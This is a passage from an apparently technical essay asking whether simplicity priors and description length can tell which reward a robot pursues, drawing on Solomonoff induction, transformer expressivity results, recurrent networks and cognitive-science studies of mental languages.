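*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that this correspondence is general. One can obtain a universal prior by feeding random programs to a universal machine or by taking a suitable weighted average over a very broad class of algorithmic hypotheses. Mathematicians already knew that the two kinds of prior agree up to constant factors. The paper shows that the two methods produce exactly the same set of priors, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights.

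One can also keep background knowledge separate from the description language. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) puts background knowledge y on an extra input tape and gives each hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν | y)), so hypotheses that have short descriptions given y start out more probable. Rathmanner and Hutter add that one can instead put y in front of the data, which is more natural if y consists of earlier observations. They argue that the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions if y included all scientific knowledge.

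That depends on whether y contains relevant information about the reward. A physics library can cover how switches work without including anything about what this robot earns points for. Background knowledge can also mislead. It never makes the true hypothesis longer, apart from a small constant, but it can shorten a false hypothesis more than the true one. A manual for a discontinued model that earned points for changes would raise the odds of B even if the new model earns points for position.

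*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes an objective, physical measure of complexity and puts prior knowledge in a separate memory bank. But it acknowledges that problems involving large-scale or artificial systems would be infeasible without information about the subject in that memory. A coffee robot is both large-scale and artificial, so the contents of the memory bank would probably matter more than the physical measure.

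If the language encodes prior knowledge, an observer can have good reasons to prefer it, but simplicity isn't one of them. That is most of what people mean when they call simplicity subjective. Neth points out that without a principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine, the theory can't explain why a long run of zeros should make us expect another zero. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2022) argues that the supposed measure of simplicity is better understood as a specific inductive assumption, so it can't justify Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also criticises the claim that the theory justifies the razor. Still, the two observers of the switch would do better to argue about the evidence from 100 earlier robots than about whose table is shorter.

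### Simplicity in the agent's own terms

Some of the relevant facts may be inside the robot. If it watches the switch with a camera, it can compute A from the latest image but needs memory to compute B. If it has a coil that responds only to changes, it can compute B directly, and A is the one that needs memory. The robot's sensors would then determine which encoding to use, and its circuits would determine which operations are basic. Two robots could have different answers without contradiction, just as a word can be easy to pronounce for speakers of one language and hard for speakers of another.

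This would help an observer infer the robot's reward only if three conditions hold. First, something in the robot must compute a reward, or at least play that role. Second, it must be possible to identify how much of the robot's parts each reward uses, so that one reward uses more than another. Third, whatever gave the robot its goal must have been more likely to produce goals that use little of those parts. The third condition can fail, because an engineer who types in a reward table by hand can install a reward that uses a lot as easily as one that uses little. The expectation that capable agents have simple utility functions also depends on the third condition, if "simple" means simple for the agent.

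Neural networks are the best place to look, because their architecture is known exactly and training chooses what they compute.

### What a transformer can keep track of

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, has no memory that it updates from step to step. At each position in a sequence, it looks back over earlier positions and takes a weighted average of what it finds there, a process called *attention*. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly which sets of sequences an idealised transformer can recognise. They make these assumptions:

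- Numbers have fixed precision, so they can take only finitely many values.
- Attention weights come from the usual softmax function, which makes them positive and add up to one before rounding.
- Each position can attend only to strictly earlier positions.
- The network gets no information about where in the sequence a symbol is. (An appendix covers networks that do.)
- The network accepts or rejects a sequence after reading all of it. (A later section extends the results to networks that generate text.)

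Under these assumptions, transformers can express exactly the tasks that temporal logic can express with "at some earlier step" as its only temporal operator, without "previously" or "since". Equivalently, they can express a task exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it.

Even checking whether something has ever happened takes some care, because attention weights can round to zero when the network spreads them over too many positions. Suppose this happens above 100 positions, and the network has to detect whether there has been an earlier request. A layer that attends to all earlier requests works until there are more than 100. But this layer can also mark each request for which it finds an earlier one. It marks only the second through the 101st, so the next layer never has to attend to more than 100 marks. The network reports an earlier request if the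 first layer finds one or the second layer finds a mark.

We can apply the condition about automata to the rewards discussed so far. The table assumes that the network receives the latest symbol directly and must compute the rest from earlier symbols.

| Reward | What happens to the memory | Can this transformer express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee after any earlier request | changes once and stays | yes |
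| All ten landmarks seen | the set only grows | yes |
| Coffee within three steps of a request | the counter restarts | no |
| B (switch just changed), reading positions | follows the previous position back and forth | no |
| A (switch is on), reading changes | flips at every change | no |

So this network can express A but not B if its inputs are positions, and B but not A if its inputs are changes. For the observers with tables, the same difference amounted to 6 bits.

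The result for B, though, depends on the transformer not receiving information about how far back each symbol lies. Many transformers in practice do receive it, and could use it to attend to the previous position and compute B. Attending to that position alone wouldn't be enough to compute parity, which depends on every earlier change.

Training results agreed with the theory. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on tasks of varying difficulty and tested them on sequences of new lengths. The networks reached 100% accuracy on every task that transformers can solve according to the theory, and consistently made mistakes on the others, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

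A *recurrent network* passes a memory from each step to the next, which makes parity easy. Let h be the stored parity bit and d the latest change. One unit outputs 1 if h + d is at least 1, and another outputs 1 if h + d is 2. The first output minus the second is the new parity. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 500. Recurrent networks were 100% accurate on parity, while the best transformer averaged about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

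These results are evidence that one kind of agent can be unable to compute a reward that another computes easily. They are less relevant to robots whose tasks are short. The theorem is about transformers that must handle sequences of any length, and a large enough transformer could handle parity for, say, ten steps by treating each case separately. A transformer that can write notes to itself may also avoid the limit. If it writes down the current parity after each change, it only has to combine its last note with the next change. The notes then serve as the memory state, and the reward is Markovian over the text that includes them.

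### Languages of thought

Psychologists have tried to work out which operations are basic for people, and different sets of basic operations predict different patterns of difficulty. The rule "exactly one of p and q" takes 3 symbols in a language with a symbol for "exactly one of", 8 with only "and", "or" and "not", and 11 with only "not both". The rule "p or q" takes 3 symbols in a language with "or", but 7 with only "not both". If longer rules are harder to learn, "exactly one" should be harder than "or" for someone who thinks in either of the two smaller languages, but no harder for someone who has a symbol for each.

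*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used such differences to compare candidate languages. People learned rules about sets of objects from examples, and the researchers tested which language best predicted their learning curves. The best-fitting language had a rich set of logical operations, more than the minimum needed to express the rules. It included quantifiers over objects, such as "every" and "some", but not quantifiers over properties.

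Later work on sequences is closer to the switch case. *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences* (Planton, Dehaene and colleagues, 2021) proposed a mental language for sequences of two sounds or images, built from nested repetitions and alternations. In five experiments, the length of a sequence's shortest description in this language predicted how complex people found it and how well they noticed violations. This measure fitted the data better than six earlier models. Written as positions, the best run under A is a repetition and the best run under B is an alternation. Both have short descriptions in this language, so it gives little reason to expect people to find one much simpler than the other.

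Researchers have to make many assumptions to infer a language from learning curves, including how people search for rules and how quickly they forget examples. A different assumption about memory could favour a different language. The experiments also measure which rules people can learn or remember, and someone can easily learn a rule without wanting what it describes.

### Is ease of learning the same as simplicity?

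Ease of learning and description length can give opposite rankings. In the language with flags and update rules, the parity reward takes 23 bits to describe and the ten-landmark reward takes 219. Yet Li and Cotterell's idealised transformer can express the landmark reward but not the parity reward.

If training gave a robot its goal, an observer should care about how often such training produces each goal. Description length matters only if it predicts this. Researchers could in principle train 1,000 robots and count. If 800 end up pursuing A and 100 pursuing B, the odds are 8 to 1, and expressing this as a difference of three bits adds no information. The counts would also depend on the training data, so even for one architecture, there may be no single ranking that holds for all training. For example, if every training run started with the switch off and lasted one step, A and B would always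 give the same reward, and the data could not favour either.

### What if the agent has no reward inside it?

In reinforcement learning, the trainer's program often computes the reward, and the robot stores only a policy. The program has a definite length in its programming language, but that length doesn't describe anything in the robot. For the switch, the best policy under B is "always flip", which requires no sensor and no memory. The best policy under A is "flip if the switch is off". A robot that sees positions needs memory to compute B, but not to do what B rewards. If it stores only a policy, it contains no reward computation whose length we could measure in its own terms.

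The proposal works better for a robot that predicts the results of several plans, scores them and picks the best. Engineers could find the part that does the scoring and measure it. Many agents may fall in between, with parts that estimate how well things are going but don't compute anything that cleanly matches a reward.

### Two readings of one mechanism

Even when a robot has a scoring part, analysts need a rule for deciding what its terms are. Suppose the robot stores the current and previous positions of the switch, and one analyst counts a quantity as a term if comparing a weighted sum of the stored values with a threshold is enough to determine it. The current position passes this test, but whether the switch has just changed does not, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it changed, from (0, 0) and (1, 1), where it stayed the same. For this analyst, A takes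 one term and B takes several.

Another analyst allows one intermediate layer of calculation. Both quantities are then single terms, and A and B are equally short. The analysts can overwrite the robot's stored positions to see what it does. These experiments could show which stored values affect the robot's behaviour, and might well reveal which reward it is pursuing. But the two analysts could agree on every result and still assign different lengths to A and B.
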